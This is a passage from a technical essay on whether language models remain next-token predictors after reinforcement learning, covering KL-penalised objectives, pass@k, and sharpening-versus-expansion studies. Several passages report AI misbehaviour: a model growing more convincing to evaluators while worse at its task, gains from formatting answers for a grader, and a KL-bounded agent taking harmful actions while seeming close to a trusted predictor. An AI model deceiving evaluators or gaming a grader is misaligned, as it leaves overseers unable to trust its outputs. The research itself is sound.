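Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, also object to the word "just". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. They allow that a sceptic could add the premise that next-token prediction fully explains everything the system does. They reply that nobody knows how to show this, and that the sceptic must also assume that understanding isn't one of the things to be explained.

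It is fair to demand a full explanation from sceptics, but too hasty to accuse them of circularity, because a sceptic could try to explain which words the model writes without assuming anything about whether writing them involves understanding. But "it predicts the next token" doesn't explain even the choice of words. For example, it doesn't explain why the model breaks a line after 76 characters instead of 60, which depends on how the network counts.

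Grzankowski and colleagues ask why a sceptic who says a model only predicts tokens should stop there, since one could also say that it only multiplies numbers. If that lower-level description leaves out something important, such as the task the engineers trained the model for, then "it only predicts tokens" may leave out something important too. They also argue that later training changes what a model is for, and they draw a comparison with biology.

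On the "gene's-eye view", natural selection acts only on genes, and organisms are the means by which genes get copied. Grzankowski and colleagues draw on the philosopher David Hull, who distinguished things that get copied from things that interact with the world. Genes get copied, but how well they spread depends on how the organisms carrying them fare. Some genetic elements spread through a genome while disrupting its ability to make proteins, and a biologist who looked only at competition between genes would miss how the genome works as a whole. Similarly, the sampling loop assembles a text from tokens, but whether the text is a good answer depends on how the tokens fit together.

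The comparison shows that an account of how something is assembled can leave out how it is organised. It is less effective against a careful defender of prediction, who can argue from the chain rule that a good predictor already has to capture the relations between tokens. However, the prediction account doesn't explain how the network captures them.

Another of their examples has a similar weakness. They imagine one model that answers questions about baseball and another that gives baking advice, and say that next-token prediction alone can't explain the difference. But a defender would say the models differ because they learned to predict different texts.

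Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, thinks the mistake is to confuse an optimisation process with the thing it produces. Evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, but someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction. Learning comes between evolution and that person's thoughts, and according to an influential theory called predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting what the senses will report next. A child might learn to add partly because addition correctly predicts what a teacher will say after "three plus three is", but an adult doing a sum just follows the steps of arithmetic, such as carrying the one, without thinking about predicting what the senses will report.

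Alexander compares AI companies to evolution, and next-token training to learning from the senses. He compares the network's own methods, such as the curves it uses to count characters, to whatever happens in a brain during arithmetic. He concludes that people and language models are predictors at the same level, and that neither is a predictor at other levels. This conclusion is stronger than he needs, and it relies on predictive coding, a theory whose scope is still debated. The example of evolution is enough to show that the goal of a training process need not appear in the workings of what it trains.

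### What the training history still predicts

The comparison with evolution does not show that language models have any particular ability, so each claimed ability needs its own evidence. Evolution produced jellyfish as well as people who can do arithmetic. Next-token training likewise produced GPT-2, which predicted well but wrote badly.

Millière and Buckner describe a sceptic who accepts that models write new text but says they only fill in gaps between familiar examples. This sceptic can point out that a superficial change to a problem sometimes makes a model fail. The rhyme studies do little to answer this, since the training text contains a great many rhyming couplets. Experiments that control a model's training text provide stronger evidence. Some models trained only on sentences whose subject and verb are next to each other still made the two agree when many words separated them.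 This shows that a predictor can learn a rule that applies beyond its examples, though a rule of grammar is far simpler than a method of proof.

The training history also remains a good guide to where models will fail, as the effect of likelihood on their accuracy shows. Hanna and Ameisen found another sign of this in Qwen-3 models with fewer than 14 billion parameters. These models could work out that one dog was left, but they still produced sentences like "there are 1 dog" because they failed to use the number in time to choose the verb.

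Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan separately for each kind of task, starting with those where planning reduces the loss most. A small model might plan for "an" and not for rhymes, because articles are common and it lacks the capacity to learn both. Teacher forcing may also weaken the pressure to plan, because the training text continues correctly even when the model fails to predict "an". Alexander accepts that training tasks shape a system's strengths and weaknesses, so his argument is compatible with this explanation.

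When a model learns from its own outputs through reinforcement learning, a badly chosen word stays in the text and can ruin the rest of the answer. Hanna and Ameisen expect that this training may put more pressure on models to plan, but they did not test this.

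## What does reinforcement learning change?

Pretraining checks each prediction against the next token in text that somebody has already written. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes the text itself and gets back only a score. Karpathy, in a review of 2025 that Willison quotes, called RL with a verifier the "de facto new major stage" of training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 as the first models to use this method successfully, and says the rest of the industry soon followed.

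### One training step on a factoring problem

Suppose the training program samples eight attempts by a model to find a prime factor of 8,051. In one attempt, the model writes that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7), and answers 83. In another, it divides 8,051 by one prime after another until it reaches 83. In the other six, the model makes a mistake along the way or ends by claiming that 8,051 is prime. A verifier divides 8,051 by each answer, then gives the two successful attempts a reward of 1 and the others a reward of 0.

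Many methods then subtract the group's average reward, here 0.25, from each attempt's reward. The successful attempts score +0.75 and the failures −0.25. Training adjusts the weights to raise the following quantity for each attempt $y$, where $A(y)$ is the attempt's score and $x$ is the question:

$$A(y)\sum_{t}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

This makes every token of a successful attempt more likely, given the tokens before it, and every token of a failed attempt less likely. If $A(y)$ were 1 and $y$ were a human text, this would be the negative of the pretraining loss. McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, writes both training procedures as simplified code, and each uses a function called "make more likely". Pretraining applies it to a token because that token came next in an existing text, while RL applies it because the attempt containing the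 token earned a high reward.

Reinforcement learning scores the whole attempt and has no correct token for each position. If a model divides wrongly by 7, catches the mistake and still reaches 83, the tokens of the wrong division get the same +0.75 as the rest. This does little harm over many attempts, because a useless step tends to appear about as often in failures as in successes, so the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel.

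The verifier can check an answer without being given a factor in advance, so the same procedure could in principle run on the 600-digit product. But all eight attempts would almost certainly fail. Every reward and the average would then be 0, so every score would be 0 and the model would learn nothing. Even on a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail in about 92% of groups.

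### What the training aims for

The step above says how the weights move, but not where they end up. For that we need the full objective. In its standard form, RL looks for the policy $p$ that maximises

$$J(p)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the KL penalty. The best possible policy has a simple formula:

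$$p^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy's probability for each answer is the base model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescaled by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to one.

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the factor is 1 for wrong answers and, for correct answers, about 148 at $\beta=0.2$ or 22,026 at $\beta=0.1$. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, then at $\beta=0.2$ the weights are 0.01 × 148 = 1.48 for success and 0.99 for failure, so the success rate becomes 1.48 / (1.48 + 0.99), or about 60%.

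| Base model's chance of a correct answer | Optimum at β = 0.2 | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.9999 | almost 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.9955 | almost 1 |
| One in a billion | 0.00000015 | 0.00002 | 0.99 |

The bottom row changes so abruptly because the penalty goes from more than the possible gain in reward to less than it. To succeed every time, a policy has to drop all the base model's wrong answers, which requires a KL divergence of at least $\ln(1/q)$ from the base model, where $q$ is the base model's chance of success. For $q=0.01$ that is 4.6 nats. At $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is then 0.46, well below the gain of almost 1 in reward. For a chance of one in a billion, the divergence is 20.7 nats and the penalty is 2.07, more than the reward for any answer. At $\beta=0.04$ that penalty falls to 0.83, which is less than the gain in reward.

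But the formula describes an endpoint that training may never reach. RL can reinforce a correct answer only if the model samples it. If the model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing that answer and makes eight attempts per group, the answer would appear in about one of every 125 million groups, whatever the value of $\beta$.

### The optimum as a Bayesian update

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) interprets this formula as an application of Bayes' rule, which favours the view that the trained model is still predicting. Bayes' rule is a way to revise a prior probability in the light of evidence. The prior is the base model, and the evidence is the statement that the answer is a good one. At $\beta=0.1$, a reward of 1 makes that evidence 22,026 times as likely for a correct answer as for a wrong one. Multiplying the prior by these likelihoods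 and rescaling gives exactly $p^*$.

They also prove that maximising the RL objective is the same as minimising a KL divergence. In the notation used here,

$$J(p)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so training can only bring $p$ closer to $p^*$. On this reading, RL matches a distribution, as pretraining does. As $\beta$ shrinks, $p^*$ approaches the distribution of the base model's answers given that they are correct. Defenders of the word "prediction" can still call matching this distribution a kind of conditional prediction.

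The same holds token by token. Suppose that the base model begins 10% of its attempts to factor 8,051 by looking for a difference of two squares, and that 90% of those succeed. Its other attempts succeed about 23% of the time, so its overall success rate is 30%. Among its successful attempts, the share that begins with squares is 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.3, or 30%. With a small $\beta$, the best policy therefore begins with squares 30% of the time, as often as the base model does in its successful attempts.

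However, the Bayesian description fits almost any result of training, much as the claim about an ideal solver fits any correct output. For any distribution $q$, we could choose the reward $r(y)=\beta\ln\big(q(y)/p_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$, and the update would produce $q$ exactly. The only exceptions are distributions that include answers with a base probability of zero, and a network that converts its scores to probabilities in the usual way gives no token a probability of exactly zero.

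When the reward is either 1 or 0, the optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so the relative frequencies of correct answers should stay the same. If the base model finds 83 by trial division four times as often as by squares, the trained model should too. A trained model that favoured squares would not have reached this optimum.

A real model might miss it partly because pretraining and RL measure the distance to their targets in opposite directions. Suppose the target gives 83 and 97 a probability of one half each, and a model always answers 83. Pretraining on samples from the target would give this model an infinite loss, because half the samples are 97, to which it assigns zero probability. The divergence in the RL objective is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which at $\beta=0.1$ subtracts only 0.07 from the reward. Pretraining therefore penalizes a model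 far more for leaving out something people write than RL does for giving up all but one correct response. Without a divergence penalty, nothing prevents this narrowing, and *SuperHF* (2023), a paper on learning from human preferences, warns that such a model could put all its probability on a single best sequence.

### Training on filtered successes

A more direct argument for continuity is that a developer can sample many attempts, discard the failures, and train the model on the rest with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. At each position, the correct next token is the one that appears in the surviving solution. This is literally next-token prediction on a new corpus, with the solutions that passed the check as the reference distribution.

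If successes earn a reward of 1, failures earn 0, and there is no penalty, an RL step moves the weights, on average, in the same direction as a small step of next-token training on the model's current successes. Subtracting the group's average reward from each reward adds a push against failures. This makes the steps less erratic but doesn't change their average direction, so the push is not a deep difference from pretraining.

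In reinforcement learning, the model generates the solutions in the corpus itself, and only those that pass a verifier are included. After each round the model generates somewhat different solutions, so the corpus changes too, while the verifier's check stays fixed. Pretraining on the same text would keep the same target distribution no matter how long it ran.

Instruction tuning also uses selected text, but people chose that text, so they must have been able to write the answers or at least recognise good ones. A verifier can accept an answer that nobody would have written. "Next-token prediction" still correctly describes the update in all these cases, but it leaves out how the text is selected, which determines what the model learns.

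Reinforcement learning can also train a model to predict the next token in text that people wrote. In Reinforcement Pre-Training, which *BOW* (2025) describes, a model reasons in writing about an existing text, then guesses the next token, and earns a reward only if the guess is exactly right. *BOW* objects to this all-or-nothing reward because many words in ordinary text are unpredictable, and proposes a softer reward based on the distribution of plausible next words.

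The distinction affects what the model learns. As with the biased coin, a model earns the most under the exact-match rule by always guessing the most likely option, and the rule doesn't reward it for reflecting how often writers choose something else. So we have to look at what earns the reward to tell whether a model is learning to match people, because the name of the algorithm and the form of the update don't show this.

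### Is "next-token predictor" the wrong name?

Several writers have argued that later training makes it false or misleading to say that language models predict the next token. Kelsey Piper's column for The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), replies to an Atlantic article that described language models as making statistical guesses about the next word. Piper borrows the term "highbrow misinformation" from Joseph Heath, who coined it for claims about climate change that are rarely literally false but leave educated readers misinformed.

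Piper's main evidence is the base version of GPT-2, which she ran on her laptop. When she typed "who was the president in 1880", the model continued the sentence with invented details about a president who resigned under fire. Today's assistants answer the question. She concludes that almost all the intelligent behaviour people see in them comes from work done after pretraining.

The example shows that a base model and an assistant behave differently, but it can't support the conclusion about where the intelligence comes from, because GPT-2 is also tiny and old. Piper partly acknowledges this when she calls it a very weak predictor. A large modern base model would know far more about 1880. And the habit of answering questions comes largely from instruction tuning, which still uses the pretraining loss. *LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word* (Dalvi, 2025) reports that instruction tuning for FLAN,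 an early instruction-tuned model, used about 250 million tokens, one for every 10,000 in pretraining.

Surprising text is likely to come next once a user has asked for it. This answers another of Piper's questions, which is how an assistant can write grammatical but deliberately surprising text if it can only produce the most likely token. She partly accepts this answer, since she says the two tasks are very similar.

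Dalvi has a better argument, because he looks at the objective term by term. The version of RL from human preferences that he describes has three terms: a reward for the whole answer, a KL penalty, and the ordinary next-token objective on pretraining text, which the developers added so that the model would not lose its ability to predict such text. He grants that the last term is next-token prediction and that the penalty is arguably a stand-in for it, since it keeps the model near a predictor. The reward term is neither, so he argues that developers "literally" did not train language models only to predict the next word, and concludes that the models do not just do that.

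In RL from human preferences, some prediction survives even in the reward. A separate reward model learns from pairs of answers that people have compared. If it scores the preferred answer $r_w$ and the other one $r_l$, its loss is

$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}}.$$

The reward model's loss is 0.13 when the preferred answer scores 2 points higher and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Training therefore makes the reward model a predictor of human judgement, and the language model learns to write what that predictor scores highly. In one study Dalvi mentions, the language model's answers became more convincing to evaluators while the model became worse at the task. A program that checks a factor by division does not predict human judgement, so RL with a verifier supports Dalvi's view more clearly than the case he analyses in detail.

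His conclusion follows for training, but it doesn't show that the finished model works in a fundamentally different way. Two models can have the same three terms in their objectives, yet one with a huge $\beta$ will barely differ from its base model, while one with a tiny $\beta$ may differ a great deal. We therefore can't judge how much training changed a model by counting the terms that aren't prediction.

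A reader commenting on Piper's column makes the obvious objection that language models are next-token predictors at every stage of production, and that later training only shifts the distribution. This is right about the interface, because a model trained by RL still outputs next-token probabilities.

But RL changes what the model's probabilities mean. In a base model, a token's probability estimates how often that token comes next in human text. After RL, it is how often the model itself will write that token at temperature 1, which is true of any model by definition. With a KL penalty and a well-trained policy, the probability can also describe the base model's successful attempts, as in the example with squares. Many current methods drop the penalty, and the probability then loses this second meaning because any mixture of correct answers earns the full reward.

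After reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities describe how often it chooses each token, rather than how likely each token is to lead to a reward. In the factoring example, starting with squares leads to success 90% of the time, and other openings do so 23% of the time. A predictor of success would output 0.90 and 0.23, which don't add up to one, while the best policy gives these openings probabilities of 0.30 and 0.70. The network might well estimate its chances of success internally, but it uses its output probabilities to choose how to begin.

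McGoldrick makes a similar point with two imaginary chess programs. One has learned from a database of grandmaster games and predicts the move a grandmaster would play. The other has explored every possible game and picks the move with the best chance of winning. It would be strange to call the second program a next-move predictor, even though it also outputs one move at a time. He accepts that "next-token predictor" is not strictly wrong for a language model, but calls it incomplete.

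The comparison helps separate the two targets, but it overstates what language models do. No model has explored every possible proof. RL starts from a network that learned from human text and tries only what that network is already likely to write. The LessWrong post *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* stresses that RL needs vastly more tokens than imitation to teach a model anything new, because in imitation every token provides information. A pass or a fail gives at most one bit, however long the solution was, and on a problem with a 1% success rate it gives about 0.08 bits on average.

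This is a good reason to think that most of a reasoning model's knowledge still comes from text, but a weaker reason to think that RL changes little, because a small amount of information can be decisive. For example, picking one answer from a billion equally likely ones takes only about 30 bits.

### Do trained models still predict ordinary text?

If later training replaces a model's target with a new one, the model should get worse at the old one. In the factoring example, the best policy at $\beta=0.2$ is right 98% of the time, so it is the good helper that predicted human answers very badly.

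Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, measured this on real models. They compared the perplexity of two families of base models, Meta's Llama 2 and the openly developed OLMo, with that of versions that developers had tuned on human preferences. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The nine test collections included web pages, Wikipedia, research papers and news stories from after the models' release, and conversations with chat assistants.

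The tuned models predicted worse than their base models throughout. This is unsurprising for web pages, but it was also true of the assistant conversations, which are close to what the tuned models learned to produce. Li and colleagues then trained every model further on text from the test collections, to see whether the tuned models' earlier ability was hidden rather than lost. The tuned models still predicted worse than the base models after this training.

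The tuned models were, however, very good at predicting their own text. They gave their most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, while the base models averaged well below 0.7 on their own text. On text by people, the tuned models were about as uncertain as the base models, or slightly more so.

The researchers collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common run of ten tokens appeared in 60% of a tuned model's answers to the same prompt. About a quarter of the answers shared a run of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence. These repeated passages came in the same order, with more varied text between them. The base models' answers didn't share this structure, even when the researchers adjusted the sampling to make them about as diverse overall as the tuned models' answers.

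Li and colleagues call the skeleton an "implicit blueprint" and suggest that it helps the model write long, coherent answers. A simple classifier that read the activations of the smaller Llama 2 model also predicted the next few tokens more accurately for the tuned version than for the base version. This is weaker evidence of planning than the rhyme experiments, because the researchers didn't test whether changing the activations changed the text. Text that repeats stock passages is easier to predict whether or not the model plans it, and Li and colleagues say that the tuned model's upcoming tokens are easier to predict because its text is more predictable.

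They also argue that the trade-off may be unavoidable. To carry out a long task, a system must be able to predict roughly what it will do later, so it must keep its own behavior predictable. But a predictor of other people's text has to preserve all the uncertainty in that text. They limit this argument to networks of fixed size, where it is plausible. However, the two demands concern different texts, and a larger network might learn to meet both and use the prompt to determine which one applies.

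The study also compares base models only with finished assistants, so it doesn't separate the effect of RL or other preference training from that of instruction tuning. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and none was a reasoning model trained with a verifier. Still, on a direct test of next-token prediction, the study found the decline that the theory predicts.

### How far from its base model can a policy go?

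When a verifier checks only the final answer, the wording of the earlier steps doesn't affect the reward. A model that wrote "apple" wherever a person would write "divide" would still earn the full reward if it reached 83. Reasoning models do sometimes write apparent nonsense in their intermediate steps. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) proves that RL with a verifier permits this drift in language without limit, while next-token training on given examples does not. In the paper's experiments, the drift appeared when the model had to learn reasoning tasks that were new to it, meaning that nobody could elicit the required behaviour from the base model.

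This strongly supports the view that RL breaks with prediction. Text that drifts away from how anyone writes is hard to describe as a forecast of what a writer would say, yet it leads to correct answers. Koller also proves that developers cannot limit the drift without limiting the expected reward. The table above shows a simple, related effect. The same penalty that keeps a model near its base model also keeps a one-in-a-billion solution rare.

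A penalty limits how far the best policy can diverge from the base model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the limit is 10 nats over a whole attempt, because the penalty for a larger divergence would exceed any possible gain in reward. For an attempt of 1,000 tokens, that is an average of at most 0.01 nats per token. This seems to imply that the trained model must behave much like the base model.

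*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows why this does not follow. The title is the principle behind the penalty, which is meant to keep the agent close to a policy that developers trust, such as the behaviour of careful people. But the penalty measures the agent's distance from a model that predicts those people, not from the people themselves. A good predictor has to allow for behaviour it cannot rule out.

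Suppose a careful person would never take a certain action, and the predictor is trained on 1,000 occasions when the person did something else. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate probabilities from counts, gives the action a probability of 1 in 1,002 on the next occasion. If the action earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ takes the action about 96% of the time. This policy diverges from the predictor by only a few nats, but its divergence from the actual person is infinite because the person's probability of taking the action is zero.

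Cohen and colleagues prove a result of this kind with algorithmic information theory, which measures how simple a pattern is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They also trained a language model with RL and found some evidence that the result matters in practice, though they say present systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. They worry that if the reward differs even slightly from what the designers want, a capable agent could do something harmful while staying formally close to a harmless predictor. They propose a stricter principle, "Don't do anything I mightn't do". In the example, an agent that followed it would presumably not take the action, because the person might never take it.

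The same arithmetic applies whether the unprecedented action is harmful or is the first line of a correct proof that no mathematician would have tried. If a predictor gives such a line a probability of 1 in 1,002, RL can make it more likely, provided that the line appears in a sample and the verifier can tell that it led to a correct proof.

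## Does reinforcement learning find solutions that the base model could not?

Reinforcement learning (RL) can only reinforce a solution that the model has written at least once. Some researchers therefore suspect that RL only makes a model reliable at what it could already do occasionally, which they call sharpening. Others report expansion, in which the trained model solves problems that its base model did not. If RL only sharpens, then the base model, a predictor of human text, would eventually have written the trained model's best proof, and someone could have found it by checking all the base model's attempts.

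### What pass@k measures

A single success rate can't separate sharpening from expansion. A model that improves from 30% to 60% may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become steadier on the old ones. Researchers therefore let each model try a problem many times and see whether any attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

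$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

The ideal predictor that factors 8,051 correctly 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 30%, a pass@4 of 76% and a pass@16 of 99.7%.

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so researchers draw a larger number of attempts, $n$, and count the correct ones, $c$. They then work out how likely it is that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ would include a correct one:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

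If 2 of 64 attempts at a problem are correct, the estimated pass@16 is 44%. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

Pass@$k$ became the standard test in the dispute because at $k=1$ it measures how reliable a model is, and at large $k$ it measures how much the model can solve at all. If the base model, given enough attempts, solves everything that the trained model solves, RL has only made it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

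The test has a limit, which the formula makes plain.

| Chance of success per attempt | 16 attempts | 1,024 attempts | 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 99.7% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 64% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0016% | 0.1% | 63% |

Many studies stop at about 1,024 attempts per problem. A problem that the base model solves once in a million attempts would almost always go unsolved in that many. If RL raised the chance to one in ten, the trained model would solve the problem within 16 attempts 81% of the time. Researchers would then conclude that RL had expanded what the model could solve, even though the base model could also have written the solution. A run of 1,024 failures shows only that the success rate is probably below about 0.3%.

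A base model can write any solution given enough attempts, so "could not" has to mean "could not within a stated number of attempts". Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that no token's probability is exactly zero, so every finite text has a nonzero probability. Even GPT-2 therefore has some chance of writing any given proof. But that chance can be too small to matter. A random guess at a 300-digit factor of a 600-digit number succeeds about once in 10<sup>300</sup> attempts, more than any computer could make.

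With a large budget, a model is also more likely to pass by luck, because most of these tests check only the final answer. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest that many studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Picking a number at random each time would give the correct answer to 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts and to nearly all of them within 8,192. Models don't guess evenly like this, but some of their successes at a large $k$ may still be luck. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even rare false successes can distort results at such budgets.

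### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started much of the current debate with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They found that models trained by RL with a verifier usually beat their base models when each model gets one attempt at a problem, but that the base models often overtake them as the number of attempts grows.

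A model trained with RL can outscore its base model with one attempt per problem but fall behind with many. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test on each attempt. After RL, the model solves 80% of the problems nine times out of ten, but each of the others only once in 10,000 attempts. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 72% and the base model 5%. With 100 attempts, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, the base model scores 99% and the trained model 80%. RL made the model much less likely to use approaches that rarely worked, including those needed for the other 20% of problems.

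Wu and colleagues looked for this trade question by question. They compared eight trained models with the models they started from, gave both models in each pair the same number of attempts, and counted the questions that only one of them solved. They allowed 4,096 or 8,192 attempts for most of the mathematics and up to 16,384 for some puzzles. The table shows four of the comparisons. The OLMo 2 comparison covers only mathematics, with 256 attempts.

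| Trained model | Solved by both | Only by the trained model | Only by the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 761 | 83 | 104 |

All eight trained models lost more questions than they gained. A question that a model solves very rarely may count as solved in one run and unsolved in the next, so chance could explain a difference as small as 16 gained against 23 lost, but not one as large as 48 against 175.

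On two kinds of puzzle, an earlier version of ProRL did better than its starting model at the first attempt but lost that lead when both had many attempts. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, it solved 96% of the questions at the first attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both solved all of them with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, it solved 28% at the first attempt and the starting model solved 4%, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30% and the starting model solved 40%. On the 2024 AIME, the starting model solved 28 of 30 problems within 8,192 attempts, while ProRL solved 25.

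RL can make a model fail on more of the problems it used to solve as training continues. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek through 300 steps of RL and tested it on a set of Olympiad problems. After 30 steps, the model solved 13 new problems but failed on 22 that it had solved before RL. After 300 steps, those numbers were 5 and 61, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%.

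Further training does not always narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset in two ways, by RL and by ordinary next-token prediction on worked solutions. On the Minerva mathematics test, the RL version solved 41% of problems with one attempt at each, and the next-token version solved 36%. With 256 attempts, the next-token version solved 67%, the base model 63% and the RL version 55%.

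### The 29 problems that RL fixed

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, asked whether a base model could already solve the problems on which RL had helped. They used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. On 29 of the problems, the base model was wrong under greedy decoding and the trained model was right. They then sampled the base model 64 times on each of these.

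| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 that the base model solved | 23.5% | 60% | 91% | 100% |

RL added no solution here that the base model lacked. But these problems were easy for the base model, which solved them almost a quarter of the time on the first random attempt. Greedy decoding made it look worse than it was because it gave the same wrong answer every time.

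Du and colleagues also analyzed a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using internal features like those in the rhyme study. A short period of RL mostly strengthened features for layout, such as the breaks between steps and the symbols around formulas. The researchers then strengthened the layout features by hand in the model as it was before RL. They graded answers both strictly, requiring the correct answer in the format that RL had rewarded, and leniently, ignoring the format. The model's strict score rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the 17.5% of the model trained by RL. Its lenient score changed much less.

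A good part of the apparent improvement in reasoning therefore came from presenting answers so that the grader could find them. After another 2,000 training steps, the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which a change of layout can't explain. RL had then improved more than the presentation of the answers, though the extra correct answers may still have been within the base model's reach.

### Sharpening a base model without any reward

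If RL only makes likely solutions likelier, then it should be possible to do the same without RL. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with a method called power sampling. It leaves the weights alone and never finds out whether an answer is correct. Instead of drawing a text $x$ with the base model's probability $p(x)$, it aims to draw it with a probability proportional to

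$$p(x)^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is greater than 1. With $\alpha=4$, a text that is twice as likely as another under the base model becomes 16 times as likely.

Power sampling resembles sampling at a low temperature, but it raises the probability of the whole text to a power rather than the probability of each next token. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to the same text. Opening B has a probability of 0.6 and leads to three different texts with a probability of 0.2 each, so the text from A is the most likely. At temperature 0.5, the program squares the probabilities of the openings, which gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a weight of 0.36, so it chooses A only 31% of the time. Power sampling with $\alpha=2$ squares the probabilities of the four complete texts. The text from A has a weight of 0.16 and the other three have 0.04 each,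 so the program chooses A 57% of the time.

A first token can look good because it leaves many mediocre continuations open. Power sampling instead favours a token that leads to one very likely continuation, so it partly accounts for what comes later.

Nobody can list all possible texts and raise their probabilities to a power, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution that is too large to write out. The program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It then decides whether to keep the new version. If the rewrites came from the base model at temperature 1, the program would keep a new text $x'$ in place of the old text $x$ with probability

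$$\min\left\{1,\left(\frac{p(x')}{p(x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right\}.$$

With $\alpha=4$, the program always keeps a rewrite that is likelier than the current version. If the rewrite is half as likely, the program keeps it one time in eight. Karan and Du draw the rewrites at a low temperature, so their formula is different, but the principle is the same. After ten rewrites, the program adds the next block.

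The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one final answer per question. The RL version had trained on problems like those in MATH500, a set of competition problems. HumanEval tests the ability to write short programs, and GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
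| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After RL on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came within four points of RL on mathematics and did better on programming. Low temperature alone produced about 19 of the 25 points gained on MATH500. Power sampling generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but it didn't lose variety as RL did. With several attempts per problem, it beat the RL model, and with many attempts it matched the base model.

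Equal scores don't prove that RL works in the same way, but Karan and Du have more direct evidence. They measured how likely the RL model's solutions were under the base model and found them concentrated where the base model's probabilities were highest. In this experiment, RL had mostly trained the model to write solutions to which the base model already assigned high probability.

This is good evidence that ordinary prediction with better sampling accounts for much of what a modest amount of RL achieves. It can't account for everything, because power sampling helps only if the correct solution is more likely than the wrong ones. Like low temperature in the chess example, it would amplify a mistake that most people share, and it would make a correct proof even less likely if the proof begins in a way that hardly anyone would choose.

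### Problems that the starting model failed 1,024 times

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) make the best-known claim, in *ProRL*, that reinforcement learning can find solutions the base model could not. They argue that earlier studies stopped training too soon, or tested models on subjects that the base model had already covered well. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, on a wider range of tasks. They kept a KL penalty but periodically reset its reference model, so that the policy could keep moving away from its starting point.

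Wu and colleagues' tests support part of the claim. On three kinds of puzzle, including colouring a network with 20 points, the earlier version of ProRL stayed ahead of its starting model at every budget they tried. Of the 48 questions that only the later version solved, 39 were outside mathematics. Those 39 made up 3.6% of its successes outside mathematics, while the other nine made up 0.7% of its successes in mathematics. Within these budgets, the expansion was real but small, and it came with a larger loss.

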